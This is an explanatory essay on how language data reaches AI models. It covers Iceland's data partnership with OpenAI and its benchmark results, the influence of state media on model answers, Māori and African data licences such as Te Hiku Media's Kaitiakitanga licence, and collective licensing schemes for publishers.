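Iceland later contributed much more, and by September 2024 it had made over 4 billion words of text available to OpenAI, along with tests of Icelandic. The ministry says OpenAI used Iceland's text in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model up to that point, but doesn't specify whether the text went into pretraining or a later stage.

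Miðeind's feedback also concerned how a model divides text into fragments. OpenAI had built its list of fragments mostly from English, so Icelandic words broke into more pieces and cost more to process. The ministry credits the exchange with helping to improve later models, especially GPT-4o, whose larger and more multilingual list also benefited speakers of other languages.

Book authors worried about copying and about models imitating them. The programme reached a compromise with the Writers' Union of Iceland, under which it would cut contributed manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffle them, and leave out the authors' names by default. As far as the ministry's account goes, the Icelandic authors got no money. American authors got money from Anthropic but no conditions on future training.

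### What anyone measured

OpenAI illustrated the partnership with a question about Donald Duck's Icelandic name. GPT-3 output a made-up name, "Donaldi Kjáni" (Donald the Fool), ChatGPT answered that the name was the same as in English, and GPT-4 gave the correct name, "Andrés Önd". The example compares three different models, and OpenAI gave no scores comparing GPT-4 before and after the volunteers' work.

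Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* offers better evidence. In one of its tests, WinoGrande-IS, models choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, so guessing earns about 50%. In another, they supply the correct endings of adjectives and nouns, which change with case and number. A third, WikiQA-IS, covers Icelandic culture and history.

| Model | WinoGrande-IS | Word endings | Culture and history |
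|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 39% | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 88% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 95% | 46% |
| Claude 2.1 | 55% | 55% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 89% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 91% | 53% |

OpenAI's models improved greatly, but so did those of Anthropic, which was not part of the partnership. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on all three tests. Larger models and better training probably account for much of the progress at both companies. Anthropic and Google could also have used Iceland's data, which is open to everyone, so the partnership's own effect is impossible to isolate. If they did use it, that would be a good result for Iceland, which wanted its language in as many products as possible.

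The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-5 had nearly mastered Icelandic word endings but earned less than half the available marks on the country's culture and history. In *Icelandic Math Eval*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 81% and 93% on competition mathematics set in Icelandic. Reasoning learned in English evidently carries over to a small language, but knowledge of Icelandic history has to come from the smaller supply of text about Iceland.

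Some of the shortfall may come from the tests. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues had three annotators with a background in Icelandic linguistics check samples from 12 sets of Icelandic test questions. The annotators found no severely flawed examples in the sample from WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted, and no valid examples in the sample from the machine-translated HellaSwag. In an Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test, one answer option mistranslated the country Turkey as *kalkúnn*, the bird. WikiQA-IS, which GPT-4o wrote and people corrected, was much better than the unchecked sets but still contained errors.

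This makes it hard to say how far other languages lag behind English. Developers usually measure the gap by translating an English test, but machine translation is worst in the languages with the least data, so a low score in one of them may reflect a weak model or a garbled question. Tests written from local material avoid this problem. In one of them, the BBC news test, chatbots did clearly worse in Hindi than in English. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so a large population doesn't guarantee good answers.

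### Why a small country got in

Iceland had almost no leverage. OpenAI would have lost very few customers by ignoring it, and the government could no longer withhold its data after publishing it openly. Newspaper B in the invented bargaining case had to accept a price of zero, but Iceland offered that price from the start because it wanted to be represented in the data, not paid for it.

It also did most of the work OpenAI would otherwise have done. The text was clean, the licences were clear, and Miðeind could recruit volunteers, write tests and discuss technical faults with OpenAI's engineers. Miðeind had its own reason to help, because its voice assistant, Embla, was going to run on GPT-4.

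The state could pay for all this over many years. The ministry's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) proposes at least 200 million krónur (roughly €1.4 million) a year for core projects, maintenance and grants. Most governments could afford that, but fewer have made their language's survival in software a national priority for a decade, or would send their president to discuss it.

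OpenAI gained a test case for small languages and good publicity. The government's press release called Icelandic the first language other than English to feature in GPT-4's development. The Icelandic project was one of six special projects connected with the launch, and the only one about a nation's language. A president trying to save the language of the sagas was an appealing story for a company with a new product. We can't tell from one success which of these advantages mattered most, but a large number of speakers clearly wasn't one of them.

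### Wales, the EU, India and Africa

In a similar deal in 2024, the Welsh government agreed to give OpenAI training data in Welsh and to set up open archives that other developers can use, according to the Welsh site Arsyllfa. Computer Weekly's *Wales partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language tech* connects the deal to the government's target of a million Welsh speakers by 2050.

Maginative's *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI was also working on Hausa and Yoruba, which each have tens of millions of speakers. Hausa speakers live in several West African countries, so a single government has less reason to pay for a national collection of Hausa text than Iceland has to pay for one in Icelandic.

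Larger languages have their own programmes. India's government runs Bhashini, which asks the public to donate recordings and translations in India's languages and offers datasets and models to developers. In Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the Gates Foundation funded African Next Voices, whose researchers recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages and released it openly. They concentrated on subjects such as farming, health and education. These are sensible priorities for useful services, but researchers and a foundation chose them, and a model trained on the recordings will learn more about farming than about local politics.

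All of these programmes favour open release, which gives the largest companies the same free access as a local startup. Some Māori and African groups use more restrictive licences for that reason.

A government can also help pay for a separate model. The EU gave €7 million to TrustLLM, a three-year project to build a model for Germanic languages, with about a fifth of the money going to Miðeind and the University of Iceland. The partners have more say over training than they would in a partnership with OpenAI. But €7 million is very little by the standards of the leading AI companies, and Icelanders may well keep using ChatGPT.

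### Good grammar and local values

A model can write faultless Icelandic and still give the answers an American would give. OpenAI's page includes a question about whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in a pram. GPT-4 answered that they do, and that many parents think the fresh air is good for their babies. The corrected version fixes only spelling and grammar, so it teaches the model better Icelandic without teaching it how an Icelander would advise a worried parent.

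The volunteers could also have affected GPT-4's values, even unintentionally, as WildChat's neutral answers did on immigration. OpenAI has shown only a few examples, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Nobody seems to have tested whether GPT-4's opinions moved closer to those of Icelanders.

Preference training may have the opposite effect. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) found that research on preference training was mostly in English and that the few multilingual efforts relied on translation. If a developer translates English comparisons into Icelandic, the model learns what the original raters liked. Ingimundarson and colleagues also cite evidence that models reproduce English-centred cultural assumptions when used in other languages.

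In 2024 the Icelandic government was preparing a campaign in which the public would help identify toxic and biased text, on the grounds that technology companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. That could give ordinary Icelanders some say in what models learn to avoid, if developers use the results.

Even in a democracy, a language programme represents some speakers better than others. OpenAI describes the volunteers' task as teaching "proper" Icelandic grammar, but 18% of people in Iceland speak Icelandic as a second language, and they may care more about a chatbot that understands them despite their mistakes. They can at least complain to a free press and, once they are citizens, vote. A government that controls the press could assemble an equally clean corpus, and an AI company that looked only at the corpus's quality and licence would have no reason to refuse it.

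### State media in the training data

Governments can get their text into a model without a partnership. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, an open collection of web text for pretraining, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages from news outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. This category includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets under government control.

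In English, state media supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of pages. The share was higher in some smaller languages, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen and 7.8% for Belarusian. State-controlled outlets wrote most of the state media text in all three languages. The Uyghurs, who live mainly in China, have no state of their own, so other people's governments supply a large part of the text that models learn their language from.

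State media also made up 7.0% of Hausa pages, but only 2.7% of that came from controlled outlets. Much of the rest probably comes from foreign public broadcasters such as the BBC's Hausa service. These broadcasters are editorially independent, but Hausa speakers don't choose their editors either.

Publishers that block web crawlers are changing the mix of state media available online. Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump began in late 2024 and came mostly from independent outlets blocking crawlers while controlled outlets remained freely available. These figures use 2025 labels for every year, which count the US broadcaster Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. Public broadcasters have good reasons to refuse free access, but each refusal leaves controlled outlets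 with a larger share of the remaining pages.

### Does it change what models say?

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this question in six studies, five of them about China. They began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open training collection, for long sequences of words that matched these articles.

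About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

Commercial companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether models had memorised this material by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from it. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for ordinary Chinese web text.

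To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web text that included neither kind of news. After the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction.

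The random set serves as a control because Chinese writing might favour China even when it is unscripted. The model's answers still described China as an autocracy after training on 64,000 random documents, but after 64,000 scripted articles they rejected that description and called China a democratic country. Scripted news can therefore change a model, but Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese, so the effect on a large commercial model could be much smaller.

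The researchers therefore asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, their choices split almost evenly.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, including Iceland, that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of a language. It compared AI models' answers about each country in its own language with their answers in English. GPT-4o judged the answers from OpenAI's two models, and Claude Opus judged those from Anthropic's two, so each judge also assessed its own answers. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable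 as the English ones, or somewhat less so.

Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the audit on 2026 models in 38 countries and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows this pattern for GPT-5.5.

A correlation across countries can't prove that state media caused the difference. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more independent writing online. The English answers aren't a neutral standard, though the result held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish for comparison. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive alone. Together with the Llama experiment, the studies are strong evidence that controlled media affects models' answers about politics, but weaker evidence of how large the effect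 is in any particular product.

State media can also reach users through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024 which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, and supplied them with state-media articles. Russian outlets, for example, wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia had annexed it. When a question came with articles only from the country whose language it was written in, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. Supplying articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but the answers agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard.

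Some developers try to remove such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how its developers filtered Russian-language text by topic to keep out state propaganda. They were responding partly to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence AI training data more than human readers. Filtering by topic can also remove independent Russian journalism about the war, which is much scarcer to begin with.

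## Community control of language data

Iceland and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, both wanted to keep a small language alive in software. Iceland published its language data for anyone to use, but Te Hiku Media decided not to release its own.

Te Hiku began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five iwi (tribes). Its staff interviewed elders who had grown up speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and taped important community meetings. According to Te Hiku's own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, the staff had digitised the archive by 2017 but found that transcribing it by hand took far too long. They needed speech recognition, which nobody had built for te reo Māori.

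### From 300 hours to a working recogniser

In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which people recorded themselves reading phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up in 10 days and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That gave Te Hiku more than 300 hours of labelled speech (audio paired with the correct text). Mahelona and Jones (2020) used this data and DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla, to build what they describe in *Indigenous ASR* as the first automatic speech recogniser for te reo Māori.

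The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds as a share of the words spoken. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. Te Hiku measured the fall to 10% on its own private test, so outsiders can't check it. NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku now uses, reports 92% accuracy for te reo Māori and 82% for speech that mixes it with English.

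Te Hiku doesn't release a model just because its error rate has improved. One new version had a lower error rate but could no longer handle the northern dialect's pronunciation of "wh" as "h". It turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. Te Hiku's language specialists held the model back until the engineers fixed this, partly by adding about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variation. Leoni and colleagues explain that Te Hiku is responsible to the five iwi, and that how the model represents them matters more than a lower error rate.

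The northern iwi have presence in this model's data, weight in its training and, through Te Hiku, a say over the rules. Few of the groups discussed so far have all three.

### What the Kaitiakitanga licence permits

Te Hiku has declined offers from outside companies for its data. Gazibara, writing for the Futures Centre, gives the main argument against selling, which is that the buyers could shape the future of the language and Māori communities could miss out on the income from products built on it.

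Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence to set its own terms. *Kaitiakitanga* means roughly guardianship, and Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. It manages them under *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols. Any benefit from the data should go back to the people it came from. Te Hiku won't release the data openly, but it considers requests for access.

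The licence has several versions for different products. The best documented version covers Papa Reo, the API for Te Hiku's language tools. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the uses this version prohibits: surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. A company could not use the API to transcribe a thousand hours of Māori radio and train a competing model on the transcripts, though a school could use it to caption a video in te reo Māori.

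Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* lets people who submit recordings for processing keep guardianship of them and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service. Under the version for Rongo, a pronunciation app, users who share their recordings instead make Te Hiku the guardian, and it may train its models on them for purposes that fit the licence's values.

Anyone who wants to use the API must first sign a legally binding agreement. Te Hiku could presumably sue a user who broke it, and could more easily cut off that user's access. But the agreement binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't cover a company that simply downloads Māori radio programmes from the web. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Copyright might protect particular recordings, but not the language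 itself. The licence's broadest prohibition may also be hard to enforce, because a court would have to decide what Māori data sovereignty requires.

The licence was still in use in 2026, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Other Māori organisations are building ways to keep control of data. Te Ao Māori News (2026) describes Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network led by Māori engineers that encrypts a group's data in storage and in transit. In November 2026, the technologist Amber Craig argued that data should stay in Māori hands and not go to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, 2026).

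### Two African licences

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, is closer to ordinary open licensing. Its designers, the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, object that open licences treat a student in Nairobi and a multinational company the same way, although only the company has the computers and staff to build a product quickly. Tarkowski (2026) explains in *NOODL* how their licence treats the two differently.

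Users in any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income may use the data for free, even commercially, if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first give a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, computing power, training or a share in the work.

The only dataset using the NOODL licence as of April 2026 was a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People who helped make the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski notes that the benefit-sharing rules are still vague and that someone would have to monitor who uses the data. Monitoring will be difficult because commercial AI companies rarely publish their training data. The licence's rule about national income also exempts Chinese companies, including some of the world's largest AI developers.

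Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, worked with the data company Way With Words on the Esethu framework (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to treat African companies differently from others. Anyone may use the data free for research and other non-commercial purposes. Companies need a separate commercial licence, and non-African companies must pay for it. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

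All income must fund more data in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language. The first dataset contains 10 hours of speech from eight isiXhosa speakers, who received what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate. Training one of Meta's open speech models on it cut the word error rate from 35.6% to 31%, though the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people.

Esethu guarantees where the fees go, but they may not raise much money. The paper projects that reinvesting them could expand the dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 within a year, but its stated assumptions don't seem to support this. Monthly income starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Over 12 months that adds up to about 16% of the original cost, enough for another 1.6 hours if the cost per hour stays the same.

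| Terms | Who may use the data free | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Nobody automatically | No set fee, but benefits must return to the community | Te Hiku, which answers to five iwi |
| NOODL | Users outside high-income countries | Users in high-income countries, in money or in kind | The dataset's provider |
| Esethu | Non-commercial users anywhere, and African companies that apply | Other companies | The organisations that hold the data |
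| CC0 (public domain) | Everyone | Nobody | Nobody, after release |

### The CARE principles and open licences

The most widely cited statement of what these licences are trying to achieve is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published in 2019. CARE stands for:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data.
- Authority to control: they have the right to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
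- Responsibility: whoever works with the data must show how its use supports those peoples.
- Ethics: their rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

The alliance wrote the CARE principles to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The FAIR principles concern whether people can use a dataset, and the CARE principles concern who benefits from it and who may refuse its use. A dataset can satisfy both, for example by appearing in a public catalogue with conditions on access.

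CARE is harder to reconcile with a fully open licence. *Huqariq* (2022) presents recordings in native languages of Peru, made with volunteer speakers. Like Te Hiku, the project aims to build speech tools for neglected languages, but it plans to release the recordings under CC0, which gives up all rights. After that, the speakers can't refuse a use they dislike or ask for anything in return.

Māori data sovereignty principles require free, prior and informed consent for all data from or about Māori, according to *Respectful Handling of Data* in the BIOSCI 738 course notes. Someone who recorded a story for a public archive in 2015 could not have known that a company might use it to train a model that imitates voices. People who agree to an open licence consent once to every future use, so their consent can never be fully informed.

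CARE doesn't bind anybody by itself. An AI company can ignore it unless a law, a funder or a contract requires otherwise.

### When withholding works

Withholding data gives a community leverage only if the buyer can't find a good substitute. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that the audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, more than three times what Te Hiku used for its first recogniser. OpenAI identified the languages with software, so some of those hours may not have been te reo Māori. Even so, OpenAI could offer Māori speech recognition without Te Hiku's archive.

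Te Hiku's staff responded with a post titled *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, they asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data and who had given it the right to build a model from that data and release it.

Other sources of Māori language data exist. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) lists collections of Māori tweets, historic newspapers and university recordings. A developer also adapted a small version of Whisper using the Māori speech in FLEURS, a public dataset from Google. The resulting model, *Whisper Small Maori*, has a poor word error rate of 30.5% according to its model card, but the developer needed no permission from any iwi to make it.

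The substitutes are worse than Te Hiku's data, at least for Te Hiku's purposes. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*. It had only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language badly. The sentences were translated from English Wikipedia and contained beginners' grammar mistakes. A translator described heavy traffic with *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. A company that trains on such material may produce a model that teaches these mistakes to learners.

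Te Hiku's own recogniser scored worse on FLEURS as it improved at recognising elders' speech. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is a bad test. It could also mean that the recogniser got worse at formal, read-aloud speech, which some users will want it to transcribe.

Withholding therefore affects how well outside models handle te reo Māori more than whether they handle it at all. In the bargaining model used earlier, the archive's price depends on how much it adds to what a company can build without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good Māori speech recogniser is worth 10 to a company and one trained on scraped audio is worth 7. Te Hiku's archive adds 3, so an equal split would set its price at 1.5. If better methods raise the value of the scraped version to 9, the price falls to 0.5.

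Synthetic speech may speed this up. Te Hiku used more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between Māori and English for training. Telkom University's article describes a Māori voice model that needed less than eight hours of recordings of one woman. A company that obtained a few good recordings could generate many more, though the new ones would contain only the accents and expressions in the recordings it already had.

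The price matters less if a community doesn't want to sell. If Te Hiku values control of the archive at more than 3, which is what the archive is worth to the company, no price can leave both sides better off. Refusing is then the right choice even if it never leads OpenAI to negotiate. Refusing also gives Te Hiku time to build its own tools before a larger competitor uses the same recordings to take over the market, a danger Tarkowski sees in open release.

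But refusing takes money and organisation. New Zealand's government invested $13 million in Te Hiku's language platform, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes the platform as a seven-year project, and Te Hiku won the funding in 2019, so it may need new funding soon. A community without such support might have to take the first offer it gets.

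Te Hiku also had a radio station that people had trusted for decades, which helps explain how it recruited 2,500 volunteers in 10 days. Reddit's users together have far more data but no comparable organisation of their own. Even Te Hiku's licence can't stop a Māori speaker from uploading videos to YouTube or selling recordings to an AI company.

### Absence, or inclusion on someone else's terms

Advocates of open data argue persuasively that most speakers of a small language also speak a larger one, and will use the larger one if their phone doesn't recognize the smaller one. In Te Hiku's five iwi, 84% of members live outside the Far North and may hear much less of the northern dialect as a result. If the big companies' products can't recognize their speech, a better tool from a broadcaster in Kaitaia may not be enough to change their habits.

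Open release also helps people without lawyers. A student making a spelling game can download a CC0 dataset and start immediately, whereas a request for permission may take weeks and fail. Te Hiku benefited from similar openness when it used Mozilla's free software to build its first speech recogniser.

Advocates of community control can reply that giving everyone the same permission benefits some groups more than others. The Papa Reo licence acknowledges the value of public tools and data but says most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from them. Governments suppressed te reo Māori for decades, and many Māori now have to learn as adults a language their grandparents spoke at home. It would be bitter if they had to buy it back from a foreign company, with that company's mistakes in it. Open release is also practically irreversible, while a community that withholds its data can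 still release it later.

Restrictive licences can even increase sharing, because some data might not be released without them. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The project never released them because no licence existed that would benefit the people who had made them.

The better choice depends on the data. Iceland lost little by giving away newspaper text and grammar exercises, and gained from every company that used them. Recordings of elders talking about their families, or about plants their grandparents used to ease pain, are much more personal, and their misuse could do more harm. A community could publish ordinary sentences for anyone to train on and keep such recordings under its own control. That would give outside models basic competence in the language, but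 it would reduce what a company might pay for the recordings.

### Who speaks for the community

Te Hiku has a better claim to represent its community than most organisations that collect data. The five iwi own it and have trustees there, and a meeting of elders and other native speakers approved its move into digital work in 2013. But people all over New Zealand speak te reo Māori, and Te Hiku answers only to the iwi of the Far North. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that its test favours the northern variety of the language, and 23 of the 37 speakers in it are men.

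Te Hiku also had to choose which speakers to prioritise, and it chose native speakers born before 1930 because it wants learners to imitate their sound. As the recogniser improved on their speech, it became slightly less accurate for younger people who had learned Māori as children, and for speech that mixes Māori with English. Duncan and colleagues call this loss acceptable because the community's priority is the native sound. Teenagers whose speech is recognised less accurately might disagree, and they are more likely than elders to use the technology.

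The researcher Te Taka Keegan is discussing guardianship of the synthetic Māori voice with the three iwi of Katipa, the woman whose recorded speech it is based on. Keegan thought that neither a university nor a national body should make the decision. Consulting her iwi respects Katipa's family ties, but the voice could also help learners from every other iwi, who have no part in the discussions.

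Okorie and Omino want communities to choose the benefits that users of NOODL, an African licence, must provide, but the licence lets the dataset's provider choose them without consulting anyone. Under Esethu, another African licence, the organisations that collected the data remain its stewards, and the published clauses of their agreement give isiXhosa speakers no vote. About 8 million people speak isiXhosa as their first language, and eight of them recorded the dataset. If a foreign company asks to license it, Lelapa and its partner will negotiate the terms.

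## Collective and compulsory licensing

Te Hiku Media has some leverage because nobody else holds recordings as good as its own. Most small publishers have nothing so scarce, and an AI company loses little when one of them refuses a deal. One remedy is collective licensing, in which a single body negotiates and collects payment for many rights holders. A compulsory licence goes further by letting developers use works without asking, in return for a payment that the law or a regulator sets.

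### Bargaining as a group

Suppose that 100 local newspapers keep their new reporting behind barriers that an AI company won't cross. Access to all 100 is worth 100 to the company. Access to 99 is worth 99.9, because the others cover much of the same news, and access to 50 is worth 90. (These figures are invented, like those in the earlier bargaining examples.)

If the company can count on the other 99 papers, a paper that negotiates alone adds only 0.1, so an equal split gives it 0.05. If all the papers negotiate this way, they get 5 in total. If they negotiate as one body, the company loses the full 100 without a deal, so an equal split gives the papers 50, or 0.5 each. Each paper earns ten times as much for the same reporting because the company can no longer rely on the others if one paper refuses.

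The gain depends on the papers staying together. If 50 of them sign separate deals, the company has access worth 90, and the remaining 50 can add only 10. Their joint price falls to 5, or 0.1 each. The company therefore has good reason to pay some papers generously to break away.

Danish publishers still negotiate as a group, through a collective founded in 2021 that represents almost the whole national news industry, including the public broadcaster. The Reuters Institute reports that the collective has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines over snippets in search results, though it still disputes the price with Google. Neither the collective nor any single Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI, and in February 2026 the collective became the first united group of publishers in Europe to sue the company.

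OpenAI tends to sign one large publisher per country, so Denmark's largest publisher may have given up a deal of its own. But the smallest Danish papers now have a stake in a lawsuit they could never have paid for alone.

### The RSL Collective and Yahoo

A much larger voluntary scheme, Really Simple Licensing (RSL), began in September 2025 and includes a free technical standard. In evidence to a House of Lords committee in January 2026 (*The RSL 1.0 Standard*), the RSL Collective said a website can use the standard to allow ordinary search while forbidding or charging for AI training and AI summaries. The older robots.txt file mostly just lets a site admit or block a crawler. Crawlers can still ignore a site's RSL terms, so RSL relies on companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, to check crawlers against them.

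The other part is the RSL Collective, a nonprofit that offers AI companies one blanket licence for all its members' content. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) describes the terms for publishers, who pay nothing to join, can leave after a month, and can still sell licences on their own. The collective will keep a percentage of the royalties to cover its costs, as the American music society ASCAP does. Members can also withhold particular content or opt out of individual licences.

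The collective is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC). In November 2026 it announced its first licensee, Yahoo, which will use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout. The group includes more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to a press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Its earlier backers include the Associated Press, *The Guardian*, USA Today, Reddit and Wikipedia.

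That number may exaggerate the group's bargaining power. In January, RSL counted over 1,500 organisations that had "announced support", including technology companies and standards bodies. An organisation can support a technical standard without letting anyone sell licences for its work.

Yahoo pays a blanket fee that rises with revenue. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, would not disclose the amount to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, and no payment to a publisher is public either. The collective divides the fee according to how much of a publisher's content Scout uses, how Scout uses it, and whether Scout credits the publisher. In an example that Deck (2026) excerpted for Nieman Lab, in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, an article that Scout only uses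 to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results that it displays and credits to the Associated Press.

Yahoo is also a publisher and helped develop the RSL standard, so the collective's first licence is with one of its own backers. That makes it weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would sign. On the day of the announcement, the analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, but that market doesn't exist yet. In April, RSL's head of partnerships, John Boyden, said that the vast majority of publishers were getting "effectively zero".

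Still, a blanket fee has an advantage for small outlets. If Scout has already paid for the whole collection, it saves nothing by leaving out a local paper, whereas under per-page pricing every additional source adds to the bill. Per-page rates can also be very low. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) covers a guide from the advertising-technology group Prebid. At the lowest rate, $0.001 a page, a paper whose pages AI systems fetched a million times a year would earn $1,000. It would need 50 billion fetches a year to match the $50 million a year that the best direct deals bring.

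### Coalitions that leave the selling to their members

The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) works on common technical standards and a licensing framework but doesn't sell licences. *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *The Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched it in February 2026. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that more than 40 members joined in October, including *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *The Atlantic*. The article appeared in Press Gazette, an associate member of SPUR.

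SPUR has no royalties to distribute, and its members remain free to sign their own deals. *The New York Times* already has one with Amazon that covers display and training. Common standards could help a small paper if AI companies applied them to everyone. But the best-known members can negotiate for themselves, and a good private offer would give any of them less reason to hold out on behalf of the others.

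The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, negotiated legal terms with the AI company Bria, and each member then signs its own contract. An executive at the alliance told Digiday that a shared template helps both sides reach a deal faster. This saves small publishers legal fees, though Bria can still do without any single publisher.

Small publishers have found some paying customers outside the chatbot market. Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers* attributes their royalties to retrieval tools that companies use internally, such as the one from Factiva, Dow Jones's business database. These companies pay for access to sources their employees need, so a specialist shipping magazine may be worth more to them than to the general public.

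### India's proposal for a mandatory licence

A voluntary collective has nothing to distribute until an AI company agrees to pay. In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed requiring payment by law. Under its plan, called "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment", developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) notes that copyright owners could not opt out. The committee rejected both the free exception that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators preferred, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

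Developers would pay a percentage of their global revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that they would owe royalties for past training. They would owe nothing until they launched a product commercially, as Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* explains.

Basing the royalty on global revenue rather than Indian revenue greatly increases what a developer owes. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion worldwide, including $500 million in India, and the rate is 1% (all three figures are invented). It would owe $100 million on its global revenue, or $5 million on its Indian revenue. India would have trouble defending the global base if other countries copied it, because twenty countries charging 1% each would take a fifth of the developer's revenue.

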